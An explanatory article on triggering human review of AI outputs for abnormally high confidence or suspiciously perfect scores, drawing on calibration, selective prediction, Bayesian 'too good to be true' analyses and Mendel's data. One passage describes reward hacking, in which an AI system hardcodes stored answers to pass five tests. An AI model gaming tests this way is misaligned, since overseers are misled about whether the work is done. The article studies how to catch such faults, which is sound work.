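# Overconfidence as a trigger for human review of AI systems

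## How AI systems call for human review

Human review of an AI system means having a person check some of the system's outputs before anyone acts on them. For example, a doctor may confirm a program's reading of a scan, or a clerk may approve a refund that a chatbot proposed. Checking every output would cancel most of the saving from automation, so operators need a rule for choosing which outputs a person should see. Most rules choose those with the lowest confidence. But some confident outputs are also wrong, and some results look too good to be genuine. Another proposal is therefore to have a person also review outputs with abnormally high confidence, perfect scores, or results far better than anyone expected.

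### The ordinary scheme

The system produces an output, such as a diagnosis or an answer to a question, and a confidence score, which estimates how likely that output is to be correct. The operator sets a threshold in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the software acts on the output with no further check. If it falls short, the output joins a queue, and a person accepts, corrects or replaces it. This kind of rule is an uncertainty trigger. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe it as a gate between a language model (a program that generates text) and the action that follows. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same rule with a stronger model instead of a human reviewer.

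*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues) studies programs that classify ovarian tumours from ultrasound images. If the program's certainty exceeds a preset value, its classification stands; otherwise a doctor reads the images and decides. In factory inspection, *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) sends every surface-defect classification with confidence under 0.90 to a human inspector. It also checks the margin between the two most likely classes, since a narrow margin is another sign of uncertainty.

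The right confidence threshold for review depends on the costs of reviews and errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, distinguishes four outcomes, based on whether the output is right or wrong and whether it is accepted or escalated. Accepting a right output costs nothing, and accepting a wrong one costs whatever harm the error does. Escalating always costs a review, which is wasted if the output was right and avoids the harm if it was wrong. Suppose that reviewers catch every error and that the confidence *p* equals the real chance that the output is right. Accepting the output then costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of an error) on average, so review costs less whenever *p* is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the threshold is 95%.

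In one variant, used in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a model is shown its own prediction and chooses between acting and escalating, without a threshold set by the operator. The threshold is implicit in the model's behaviour and differs from model to model, so an operator can find it only by testing.

### Three ways to read confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups methods for estimating a language model's confidence by whether they use token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or the model's own stated confidence.

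A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, which shrinks as the text gets longer. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which for *n* tokens is the *n*th root of the product. Three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have a product of 0.684 and a geometric mean of about 0.88. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compare the geometric mean with the plain average, computed over either the full response or the final answer only.

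Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, given the text before it. Alves and Vermeersch stress that nothing computed during generation is the probability that the whole answer is correct. For example, if a model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation and then reasons correctly from it, the wrong final figure follows from the lines above it. Ma and colleagues point out that the tokens of that figure can be highly likely.

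An operator can obtain a stated confidence by prompting the model to rate its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, uses both a scale from 0 to 100 and a set of ten labelled grades. The method uses only the model's text, so it works even when a company does not release token probabilities. But Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that the rating's calibration depends on the format and wording of the request. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the rating mostly reflects how likely the model is to keep an answer when it could later withdraw it. If so, a wrong answer gets a high rating whenever the model is likely to keep it.

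To measure agreement among samples, the operator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the most common answer appears. In the worked example in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), 6 matching samples out of 10 give a confidence of 0.6. Free text is harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore group samples by meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They put two sentences in the same group when each implies the other, then measure how widely the samples spread across the groups.

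Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works well for detecting arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib in some samples and names a close relative of it in others. The check doesn't detect errors that the model repeats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists several sources of these errors, including a memorised shortcut, a misconception shared by every sample, and a habit of favouring an option for its position in a multiple-choice list. If a mistake is common in the training text, all ten samples may repeat it, giving a confidence score of 1.0.

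A confident error is a wrong output whose confidence, however it is measured, is above a stated threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* sets the threshold at 0.9 and observes that a gate can escalate only errors with confidence below it.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the outputs with confidence *p* is correct:

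P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

In practice, few outputs have exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort outputs into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The invented figures below describe a system that has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where confidence in the chosen answer cannot fall below 50%.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
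|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 100 | 55% | 54 | 54% |
| 60–69% | 100 | 65% | 63 | 63% |
| 70–79% | 200 | 75% | 144 | 72% |
| 80–89% | 200 | 85% | 156 | 78% |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 340 | 85% |

This system is overconfident in every bin. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by one point in the lowest bin and ten points in the highest. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 6.3 points.

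A review rule needs confidence scores that are well calibrated and that also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Low calibration error does not guarantee this ranking. The system is right 75.7% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 75.7%, but the operator could not tell which answers were doubtful. Lin and colleagues make this point with the same kind of constant predictor.

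### Selective prediction

Statisticians studied the accept-or-escalate rule long before language models, under the name selective prediction. Lin and colleagues trace it to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, treats acceptance with escalation as a form of selective prediction. It describes the approach as closely related to "learning to defer", in which training also accounts for how well the person who receives the escalated cases performs.

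For a threshold *t*, two quantities matter:

coverage(*t*) = P(confidence ≥ *t*)

risk(*t*) = P(wrong | confidence ≥ *t*)

Coverage is the share of outputs that the system handles alone, and risk is the error rate among them. In the invented example, accepting everything gives full coverage and a risk of 24.3%. A confidence threshold of 70% lowers coverage to 80% and risk to 20%. At 90%, the system handles 40% of the answers alone, and 15% of those are wrong. People review the other 600 answers, of which 183 are wrong. If confidence ranks the answers reasonably well, raising the threshold reduces the error rate among the answers the system handles alone, but gives reviewers more work.

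To choose a threshold, an operator grades a set of past outputs, tries several candidates and keeps the lowest one whose risk is acceptable. In a small sample, a threshold can look safer than it is by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) adds a safety margin to the observed error rate before comparing it with the target. One such margin is √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*), where *n* is the number of accepted outputs and γ is the tolerated chance that the bound fails. With 60 errors among 400 accepted answers (15%) and γ = 0.05, the margin is about 6 points, so the operator can claim a risk of at most about 21%. Testing several thresholds on the same sample requires a wider margin. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the graded ones.

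Even a sound guarantee of this kind covers only an average, and Alves and Vermeersch caution that an accuracy target for the accepted answers does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. How well the whole system works also depends on the reviewers. Konuk and colleagues show that if a measure counts only the program's own errors, referring every patient looks best, because a program that decides nothing makes no errors. They also count the doctors' errors on referred cases.

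### Triggers at the upper end

An upper trigger sends an output to human review when its confidence or score is abnormally high. Proposed upper triggers differ in what they check, and evidence for one kind does not necessarily support another.

The simplest kind of trigger is based on the system's confidence. If that confidence normally lies between 60% and 95%, the operator might have a person check any answer at 99.9%. This differs from a routine audit. Alves and Vermeersch advise people to review a fraction of high-confidence answers to notice when conditions have changed and to collect data for retraining. They treat these as answers that nobody otherwise inspects, and do not assume that answers are more likely to be wrong when confidence is high.

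Another kind of trigger is a perfect or ceiling score. The score comes from a grader, such as a set of exam questions or automatic tests of a program, and often covers a whole run of work rather than one answer. The ceiling is the best score that honest work can reach. It is often the top of the scale, such as 100 out of 100, but it can be lower. If 3 of the 100 entries in an answer key are wrong, a candidate with perfect knowledge scores 97, and a score of 100 suggests that the candidate has seen the key. Physics and logic also set ceilings. For example, no program can correctly add up a list of numbers without reading all of them.

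The third kind of upper trigger compares a result with a reference expectation, which may be a forecast, a past record or a known limit. It can flag a suspicious result that is well below any ceiling. If successive versions of a system scored 38, 40 and 41 on a test and the next one scores 70, the result is far outside the record. Someone has to write the expectation down beforehand, with some idea of how far results usually differ from it, because otherwise "better than expected" means only that the result surprised whoever looked at it.

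The two triggers that look at scores are aimed largely at reward hacking, where a system gets a high score by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the intended task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that training rewards proxies for what people want, such as passing tests in place of working code. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists and checks the program on five example lists. The system writes a program that recognises those five lists and prints the stored answers. It passes every test but fails on a sixth list. An uncertainty trigger can miss this because the system may be highly confident, with good reason, that the program will pass the tests.

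### Why overconfidence cannot be the trigger

Operators cannot use overconfidence to choose individual outputs for review. A system is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy over a group of outputs, and a single output has no accuracy rate. It is right or wrong, and nobody knows which before the review. An answer given with 97% confidence looks the same to the operator whether the system is well calibrated or overconfident.

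Knowing that a group of answers is overconfident is still useful, but it leads to a different remedy. An operator with the table above would learn that answers in the top bin are right 85% of the time, and could relabel them with 85% confidence. If the task requires 90% accuracy, the ordinary uncertainty trigger would then send the whole bin to people. Alves and Vermeersch note that standard corrections of this kind keep outputs in the same order of confidence, so correcting for overconfidence gives no reason to single out the most confident answers for review. Likewise, if a system is overconfident on tax questions, it makes sense to trigger review by topic.

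### What the evidence has to settle

Do current schemes for requesting human review miss confident errors? And is very high confidence, or a very high score, itself evidence of a fault? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other.

These questions have different answers for the invented system. At a threshold of 90%, 60 wrong answers pass without review, so confident errors do escape. But the answers at 90% or more are also the most accurate. Suppose the operator keeps the budget of 600 reviews but spends it on the 200 answers below 70% and the 400 at 90% or more. The system then handles the middle 400 alone, and 100 of those are wrong, so adding the upper trigger lets 40 more errors through. The upper trigger would let fewer errors through if the system's accuracy dropped sharply at the very top of its confidence range.

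If confident errors are common but high confidence does not indicate error, an operator can raise the threshold for accepting outputs, audit accepted outputs at random or add an independent check. An upper trigger, which sends high-confidence outputs to review, is worth using only if its yield, the share of reviewed outputs in which the reviewer finds a real fault, is higher than the yield from the same number of reviews elsewhere.

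## Probability theory on when a better result should lower trust

The yield of an upper trigger is the probability that something is wrong, given a very good result. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, it depends on how often faults occur and how often sound work gets an equally good result.

### A test that may be broken

Suppose an AI system takes a test of *n* items. With probability *e* the test is faulty and gives a perfect score whatever the system does, perhaps because the grading program passes everything. Otherwise the system passes each item with probability *a*, independently of the others, so a sound test gives a perfect score with probability *a*ⁿ. The share of perfect scores that come from a faulty test is then

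P(fault | perfect score) = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *a*ⁿ)

Suppose 1% of tests are faulty, a faulty test always gives a perfect score, and a system would pass 90% of items on a sound test. If the system gets a perfect score on 20 items, there is an 8% chance that the test is faulty. On 50 items the chance rises to 66%, because a sound test would give this system a perfect score only about once in 194 attempts. For a system that would pass 99% of items on a sound test, the chance after a perfect score on 50 items is under 2%.

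| Honest pass rate per item | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 8% | 66% | over 99% |
| 99% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

A perfect score is weaker evidence of a fault when the honest pass rate is higher. If that rate is 99.9%, an operator who reviews every perfect score on 50 items reviews 95% of all runs and finds faults barely more often than by picking runs at random. A longer test makes a perfect score stronger evidence, but the length needed grows quickly as the honest pass rate rises. A perfect score becomes more likely than not to come from a fault at 44 items if the honest pass rate is 90%, and at 458 items if it is 99%.

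In this model, a score of 49 out of 50 rules out a faulty test, since a faulty test always gives 50. Real faults don't always produce a perfect score. If the system has seen a leaked answer key that covers most of the items, its score will be high but perhaps below 100%, in which case a trigger set at exactly 100% will miss the fault.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how well the system would score without a fault, which is usually what the test was meant to measure. Modest doubt about that estimate can remove most of the case for suspicion. Suppose the previous version of the system passed 90% of items, and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version has improved to 99%. After a perfect score on 50 items, the chance of a fault is 13%, compared with 66% when the calculation leaves out possible improvement. The most likely explanation is now that the system has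 improved, with a probability of 80%.

### Unanimous witnesses

Operators usually care about a faulty test because it misleads them about something else, such as whether a system is safe to use. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out how a hidden fault in a test affects the conclusion drawn from it. Their main example is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick a culprit from a line of six people.

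Gunn and colleagues took error rates from an earlier experiment with simulated crimes, in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% still picked somebody. Spread evenly over six people, that gives a 13% chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect. The researchers then assumed that 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that each witness in a biased parade picks the suspect with probability 90%, guilty or not. They also assumed that, before any witness makes a choice, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

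Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt is 79% after one identification, 91% after two and 94% after three, then falls to 59% after ten unanimous identifications and 52% after thirteen. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

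Each added identification makes it more likely that the parade was biased. A witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time in a fair parade and 90% of the time in a biased one, so every further identification multiplies the odds of bias by about 1.7. The first few identifications still raise the probability of guilt, because they also make it very unlikely that the parade was fair and the suspect innocent. After three witnesses, further identifications can do little more to rule out that possibility, but they keep raising the probability of bias. Identifications in a biased parade carry no information about guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back towards its starting value of 50%.

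The probability of guilt does not fall below 50%, because unanimity cancels the evidence of guilt but would suggest innocence only if biased identity parades were more common when the suspect is innocent. Gunn and colleagues make the corresponding point about a Roman pot that a laboratory tests repeatedly for British clay. A contaminated pot tests positive 90% of the time, whatever its origin. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, a long run of positive tests leaves the probability of British origin at 80%. If the test still distinguishes slightly between the two origins in contaminated pots, the probability falls at first and then rises again towards certainty.

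The paper connects this with a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court with 23 judges in capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn. Using error rates estimated for modern juries and assuming that 1% of trials are biased, Gunn and colleagues calculate that the probability of guilt is 95% after 21 votes to condemn, 79% after 22 and 59% after 23. They conclude that a decision rule with a threshold also needs an upper threshold wherever such a failure is possible.

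### When agreement is normal

Belief falls in these examples only because honest witnesses sometimes disagree. In *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), a University of Adelaide press release about the paper, co-author Derek Abbott contrasts people who saw a suspect briefly with people the suspect held hostage for a month. The hostages would all recognise their kidnapper, so their agreement is no reason for suspicion. They are like the system with a 99.9% pass rate.

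Gunn and colleagues' example from cryptography also works this way, although they present it together with the others. Encryption software often must check whether a very large number is prime. The Rabin–Miller test does this in repeated random rounds. A prime passes every round, while a composite number (a product of smaller numbers) passes each round with probability at most 1/4. After *k* rounds, the chance of accepting a composite is at most 4⁻ᵏ, so 64 rounds are enough to meet the usual standard of 2⁻¹²⁸.

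That figure assumes a working computer. Gunn and colleagues estimate that any given bit of memory flips by accident with probability 10⁻¹⁹ per second, and they show how a single flipped bit could make a program accept composite numbers as prime. Over a month in memory, the chance *f* of this flip is 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. The chance of accepting a composite is then

4⁻ᵏ × (1 − *f*) + *f*

which never falls below *f*, more than 2⁸⁰ times the standard. After about 21 rounds the hardware is the larger risk and further rounds add almost nothing.

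But further passes do not reduce trust, because a prime also passes every round on a working machine. The example shows a limit on how much repeated testing can establish, but gives no reason to suspect a number for passing. The paper considers error-correcting memory as a remedy, which makes the fault rarer.

### Gelman's objection

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, criticised the identity-parade result in a blog post also titled *Too good to be true*. He suspected that the conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence, and he found no data on identity parades in the paper. He agreed that the mathematics was somewhat relevant to real problems, but objected to people's readiness to apply it to a particular real situation.

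The complaint about data is partly fair. The identification rates come from an experiment, but Gunn and colleagues assumed for their analysis that 1% of parades are biased and that the chance of identification in those parades is 90%.

The assumption that witnesses are independent is the more serious problem. The model gives each witness in a fair parade a separate 52% chance of identifying a guilty suspect, so they agree only by luck. Real witnesses to one crime share the same lighting and distance. Suppose that half of all crimes happen in plain view, where each witness later picks the culprit 90% of the time, and half happen in the dark, where each does so 14% of the time. The average is still 52%, but with everything else in the model unchanged, the probability of guilt is now 97% after three unanimous witnesses and levels off at 98% without ever falling, because unanimity has become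 common in fair parades.

Shared circumstances can also lead witnesses to make the same mistake. Readers replying to Gelman pointed out that one striking feature, such as blond hair, could lead every witness to pick the same person without any police misconduct. In the calculation, this has the same effect as a biased identity parade.

The possibility of a fault limits how much a perfect result can support a claim, whatever the pattern of dependence. Suppose that if the claim is false, a fault still produces a perfect result with probability *e*. A perfect result then has a probability of at least *e* if the claim is false and at most 1 if it is true, so it can multiply the odds in favour of the claim by at most 1/*e*. With *e* at 1%, even odds can rise to at most 100 to 1, however long the test. A second test whose faults are independent of the first test's can raise this limit, to a factor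 of 10,000 if both tests have fault rates of 1%.

The fall in belief has weaker support, because it requires perfect results to be much rarer in sound runs than in faulty ones. An operator can check this without assuming independence by replacing *a*ⁿ with the measured share of sound past runs that got a perfect score. The same check applies to agreement among repeated samples from a language model. Ten identical answers are not a sign of error if the model usually gives ten identical answers to questions it gets right.

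### Scores without a ceiling

Many results, such as the profit of a trading program, have no perfect score. The score is *S* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the true value and *E* is the error. Whether a higher score is evidence of a higher *V* depends on how often *V* and *E* each take extreme values.

The simplest case has independent normal (bell-curve) distributions for both, centred on zero. The expected true value is then

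*S* × variance of *V* / (variance of *V* + variance of *E*)

which is *S*/2 when the variances are equal. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, illustrates this with imaginary medical trials. A treatment that scores 4 has an expected benefit of 2, and luck accounts for the other 2. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the benefits, the expected benefit is a tenth of the score. In both cases it rises in a straight line, so among trials of equal quality the treatment with the best score is still the best choice.

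Whether high scores deserve review here depends on what counts as a fault. With both variances equal to 1, the chance that a treatment is worse than average falls from 24% at a score of 1 to 0.2% at a score of 4. But the chance that the score overstates the benefit by more than 1 rises from 24% to 92%. An operator who wants to catch bad treatments should therefore review the low scores. Correcting exaggeration doesn't require review, because the operator can halve every score.

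Neyman then supposes that half of the trials have errors with standard deviation 1 and half have errors with standard deviation 3, and that nobody knows which are which. The expected benefit is now 0.64 at a score of 2.5, but only 0.52 at a score of 4.5. Between those scores, a higher score makes it much more likely that the trial was noisy, and this outweighs the better result. Beyond that, the expected benefit rises again, reaching 1.0 at a score of 10, because even the noisy trials carry some information.

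In another version, the size of a trial's errors follows a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit. The expected benefit then peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and keeps falling as the score rises further, so no score would justify expecting a benefit in the top quarter.

### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre, and a heavy tail means that extreme values are fairly common. A common example is the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve near the middle. About 6% of its values lie more than ten units from the centre, compared with a fraction of about 10⁻²³ for a standard normal distribution.

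*Bayesian surprise* (2017), a blog post on statistics, compares the case where true values follow a normal distribution and errors follow a Cauchy distribution with the reverse case. The table gives the most likely true value for several scores in each case, and when both distributions are normal.

| Score | Normal values, normal errors | Normal values, Cauchy errors | Cauchy values, normal errors |
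|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 9.80 |

With Cauchy errors, the estimate rises until the score reaches 2, then falls back towards zero, the average expected before seeing any score. With Cauchy true values, a score of 10 is almost entirely believable. If both distributions are Cauchy, the true value is likely to be near either zero or the score. A review is especially useful in this last case, because the score alone isn't enough to distinguish a genuine exception from a large error.

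To see why the estimate falls back, let *p*(*v*) be the probability density of the true value and *f* that of the error. After a score *s*, the density of the true value is proportional to

*p*(*v*) × *f*(*s* − *v*) / *f*(*s*)

Suppose the ratio *f*(*s* − *v*) / *f*(*s*) tends to 1 for every fixed *v* as *s* grows. Then an extreme score is about equally likely under every ordinary true value, so it gives no evidence about which one is right, and belief returns to *p*(*v*). A full proof needs one more condition, for example that the ratio stays below some function *k*(*v*) for large *s*, where the integral of *k*(*v*)*p*(*v*) is finite. Cauchy errors with normal true values meet both conditions. Normal errors fail the first because the ratio grows without limit when *v* is positive.

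Statisticians found this result while looking for ways to stop outliers (extreme observations) from distorting estimates. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to de Finetti in 1961. In 1973, Dawid proved sufficient conditions for it when the unknown quantity shifts the observations up or down, as *V* does here. In 1979, O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to verify, and in 1990 he introduced "credence", a measure of how far to believe one source of information when it conflicts with another. A density that shrinks like |*x*|⁻ᶜ far from its centre has a credence of *c*. The Cauchy distribution has a credence of 2, and Andrade and O'Hagan assign the normal distribution infinite credence.

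Credences add when independent observations agree. Three similar scores with Cauchy errors have a combined credence of 6, which can outweigh an expectation with a credence of 4. A surprising measurement is therefore worth repeating, provided the repeats do not share the same fault.

The conclusion changes when the true value multiplies the error instead of adding to it, as it might for a measured speed-up. Andrade and O'Hagan assume that the error's density has credence ρ + 1 and that the average of *v* raised to a power slightly above ρ is finite. As the observation grows, the density of the true value then approaches a multiple of *v*^ρ × *p*(*v*), which gives more weight to large values than *p*(*v*) does. An extreme observation therefore keeps some influence, but that influence levels off as the observation grows.

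O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of such theorems and warn that the theorems do not come close to covering models as complex as those routinely used in practice.

### Selecting everything above a threshold

A trigger selects all results above some level, not results with one exact score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems about this kind of selection. Both require the true value and the error to be independent. In the notation used here, the expected *V* among results with *S* ≥ *t* returns to the ordinary mean of *V* as *t* grows if:

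- *V* has a finite mean;
- *E* is subexponential, which means that P(*E*₁ + *E*₂ > *x*) / P(*E* > *x*) tends to 2 as *x* grows, where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are two independent errors;
- for some power *r* greater than 1, *t*^*r* × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*E* > *t*) tends to 0.

The second condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. The third condition requires the tail of *V* to be sufficiently lighter than the tail of *E*.

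In the other theorem, the expected *V* instead grows without limit if *V* has a finite mean and no upper bound, and if P(*E* > *t* + 1) / P(*E* > *t*) tends to 0 as *t* grows. Normally distributed errors satisfy the condition on this ratio.

Some errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. If the chance of an error above *t* is e⁻ᵗ (where e ≈ 2.718) and *V* is standard normal, the expected *V* levels off at 1 as the score rises, so raising an already high score barely changes it.

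Whether the errors are independent of the true value *V* matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which *V* is standard normal and the errors are normal with variance 4 when *V* lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors have no heavy tails and average zero at every value of *V*, yet nearly all the very high scores come from values of *V* in that middle range with large errors. The paper gives the limit of the expected *V*, as the score threshold rises, as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because values near 1 require the smallest error in that range to reach the threshold. Either way, selecting for ever higher scores stops improving the true value.

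The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same subject, uses it for an outcome as bad as if nobody had selected on the score at all, and one reader objected that this is not very bad. As with the unanimous witnesses, an extreme score becomes uninformative. It indicates a worse-than-average result only if large errors are more common when the true value is low.

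### How heavy real errors are

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined reported uncertainty. If the errors were normally distributed and the uncertainties accurate, about 6 pairs in 10 million would differ by more than five times that uncertainty. The actual share was 2% in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics and 12% in the comparisons between laboratories. The distributions had heavy tails, often close to those of a Cauchy distribution.

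Bailey attributes large disagreements mainly to mistakes and to influences that nobody had considered. For example, stray electric current from a local railway disturbed the magnets of a particle accelerator near Geneva in its first years. Ordinary estimates of uncertainty leave out such causes, so a reported margin of error is a poor guide to how often a result will be far off.

Heavy-tailed errors alone do not make an extreme result doubtful, because true values can have heavy tails too. According to a comment on Neyman's essay, a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution fits the effects in a large database of medical trials, measured relative to their uncertainty, so readers should discount very large effects only slightly. In AI, Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, were consistent with light tails.

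### When an upper trigger is worth using

The two-state formula gives a general test. Let *e* be the share of runs with a fault that pushes the score up to the trigger, and *q* the share of sound runs that reach the trigger honestly. The trigger's yield is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *q*). If the same reviews would find faults at a rate *y* elsewhere, and a fault does equal harm in both places, the upper trigger does better when

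*q* < *e* × (1 − *y*) / ((1 − *e*) × *y*)

If 1% of runs are faulty and 30% of reviews elsewhere find a fault, then *q*, the share of sound runs that reach the trigger, must be below 2.4%, or about one in 42. A perfect score on a long test can meet this condition if the system is well short of perfect and its record is stable. A measurement far outside the known spread of true values can also meet it if measurement errors have a heavier tail than the true values.

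The condition fails when a system often reaches the maximum score legitimately, or when there is a fair chance that a new version has improved. It also fails when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, because the highest scores then go to the best results.

A trigger based on the confidence of a single answer is harder to justify, because many models are often very confident about easy questions. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong but given with 99.9% confidence, and that 40% of its other answers have the same confidence. If people reviewed every answer at that level, only 2.5% of the answers they reviewed would be wrong. For that share to reach 30% with the same number of confident errors, the model would have to give that confidence to no more than 2.4% of its other answers.

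## Suspiciously good results in science and school testing

Scientists and school officials have investigated results that seemed too good since at least the 1930s. Their experience gives some idea of how often sound work produces a result good enough to set off an upper trigger, which cannot be worked out from theory.

Most of this evidence is retrospective. Somebody noticed a strange result, investigated it and published the findings. A case like this can show that a particular pattern sometimes comes from a fault, but not how often, because nobody counted the equally good results that turned out to be sound. To measure how often, investigators have to decide in advance which results to examine, examine all of them, and compare them with results that looked ordinary. Such prospective checks are rare, but there is a good one from Chicago's schools and a rougher one from a medical journal.

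### Mendel's peas

Between 1856 and 1863, the monk Gregor Mendel crossed thousands of pea plants and recorded how their offspring inherited traits such as seed shape. His theory predicts fixed ratios. For example, hybrids of round-seeded and wrinkled-seeded peas should produce about three round seeds for every wrinkled one, with some chance variation. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher compared Mendel's counts with the predicted ratios and found less chance variation than expected.

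Fisher used the chi-square statistic, which measures how far a set of counts lies from the expected values. For each category, the statistician squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results. Mendel counted 7,324 seeds in his seed-shape experiment, so the theory predicts 5,493 round and 1,831 wrinkled. He reported 5,474 and 1,850, which is 19 away in each category:

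19² / 5,493 + 19² / 1,831 = 0.066 + 0.197 = 0.263

If the theory is right, a comparison of two categories has a chi-square of 1 on average. It is 0.263 or less about 39% of the time, so this experiment is unremarkable. But chi-square values from independent experiments can be added, and the total should be close to the number of independent comparisons. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2010) reproduces Fisher's totals, and the last column below follows from them.

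| Mendel's experiments | Expected total | Actual total | Chance of a fit at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Egg and pollen types | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Sample plants shown as illustrations | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

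Only one of the six groups looks strange by itself. Taken together, they fit the theory so closely that honest experiments would fit it as well only about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated a million repetitions of the experiments and got a figure closer to 2 in 100,000.

Fisher was also suspicious because Mendel reported the counts he expected even where his expectation was wrong. To find out which round-seeded or purple-flowered plants carried a hidden recessive trait, Mendel grew offspring from each plant and looked for the trait among them. In theory, two-thirds of the plants are carriers. In one series he tested 600 plants with ten offspring each. A carrier has a (3/4)¹⁰ chance, or 5.6%, of producing ten offspring that all lack the recessive trait, and Mendel would then have misclassified it as a non-carrier. He should therefore have found about 377 carriers. He reported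 399, almost exactly the 400 he would have expected if he had overlooked this problem. The same thing happened in the experiment on three traits, and Fisher calculated that a total deviation this large toward Mendel's expectation should occur once in 444 trials.

Fisher concluded that somebody had falsified most of Mendel's data, and suggested an assistant "who knew too well what was expected". Pires and Branco, who count at least 50 papers on the controversy between 1964 and 2007, offer an explanation that doesn't involve fraud. If Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its fit was among roughly the worst 20% that chance would produce, and reported only the better of the two results, a fit as close as his would occur about one time in three. Mendel mentions further experiments without giving their results, but in the one case where he says he repeated an experiment because of a poor ratio,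 he gives both results.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, reject the accusation altogether. They argue that Mendel may not have grown exactly ten offspring per plant, and that in the three-trait experiment he could have identified flower colour from seedlings, which would have let him check many more. If so, Fisher's corrected expectation was wrong. They also suspect that two of the experiments used the same plants, in which case those two results were not independent. This would not change the expected total, and would make unusual totals only slightly more likely.

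Their regrouping of the data is less convincing. It brings the chi-square total to between 86 and 91, against an expected 88, by adding four plants that Mendel described as extremes. By the formula above, those four plants contribute about 41 of the total, compared with about 4 for four plants taken at random. Mendel picked them from about 500 plants because they were unusual. Ellis and colleagues reply that the illustrative plants in Fisher's table were not a random sample either. But without any illustrative plants, the total is 29 where 64 is expected, so the fit is still too close.

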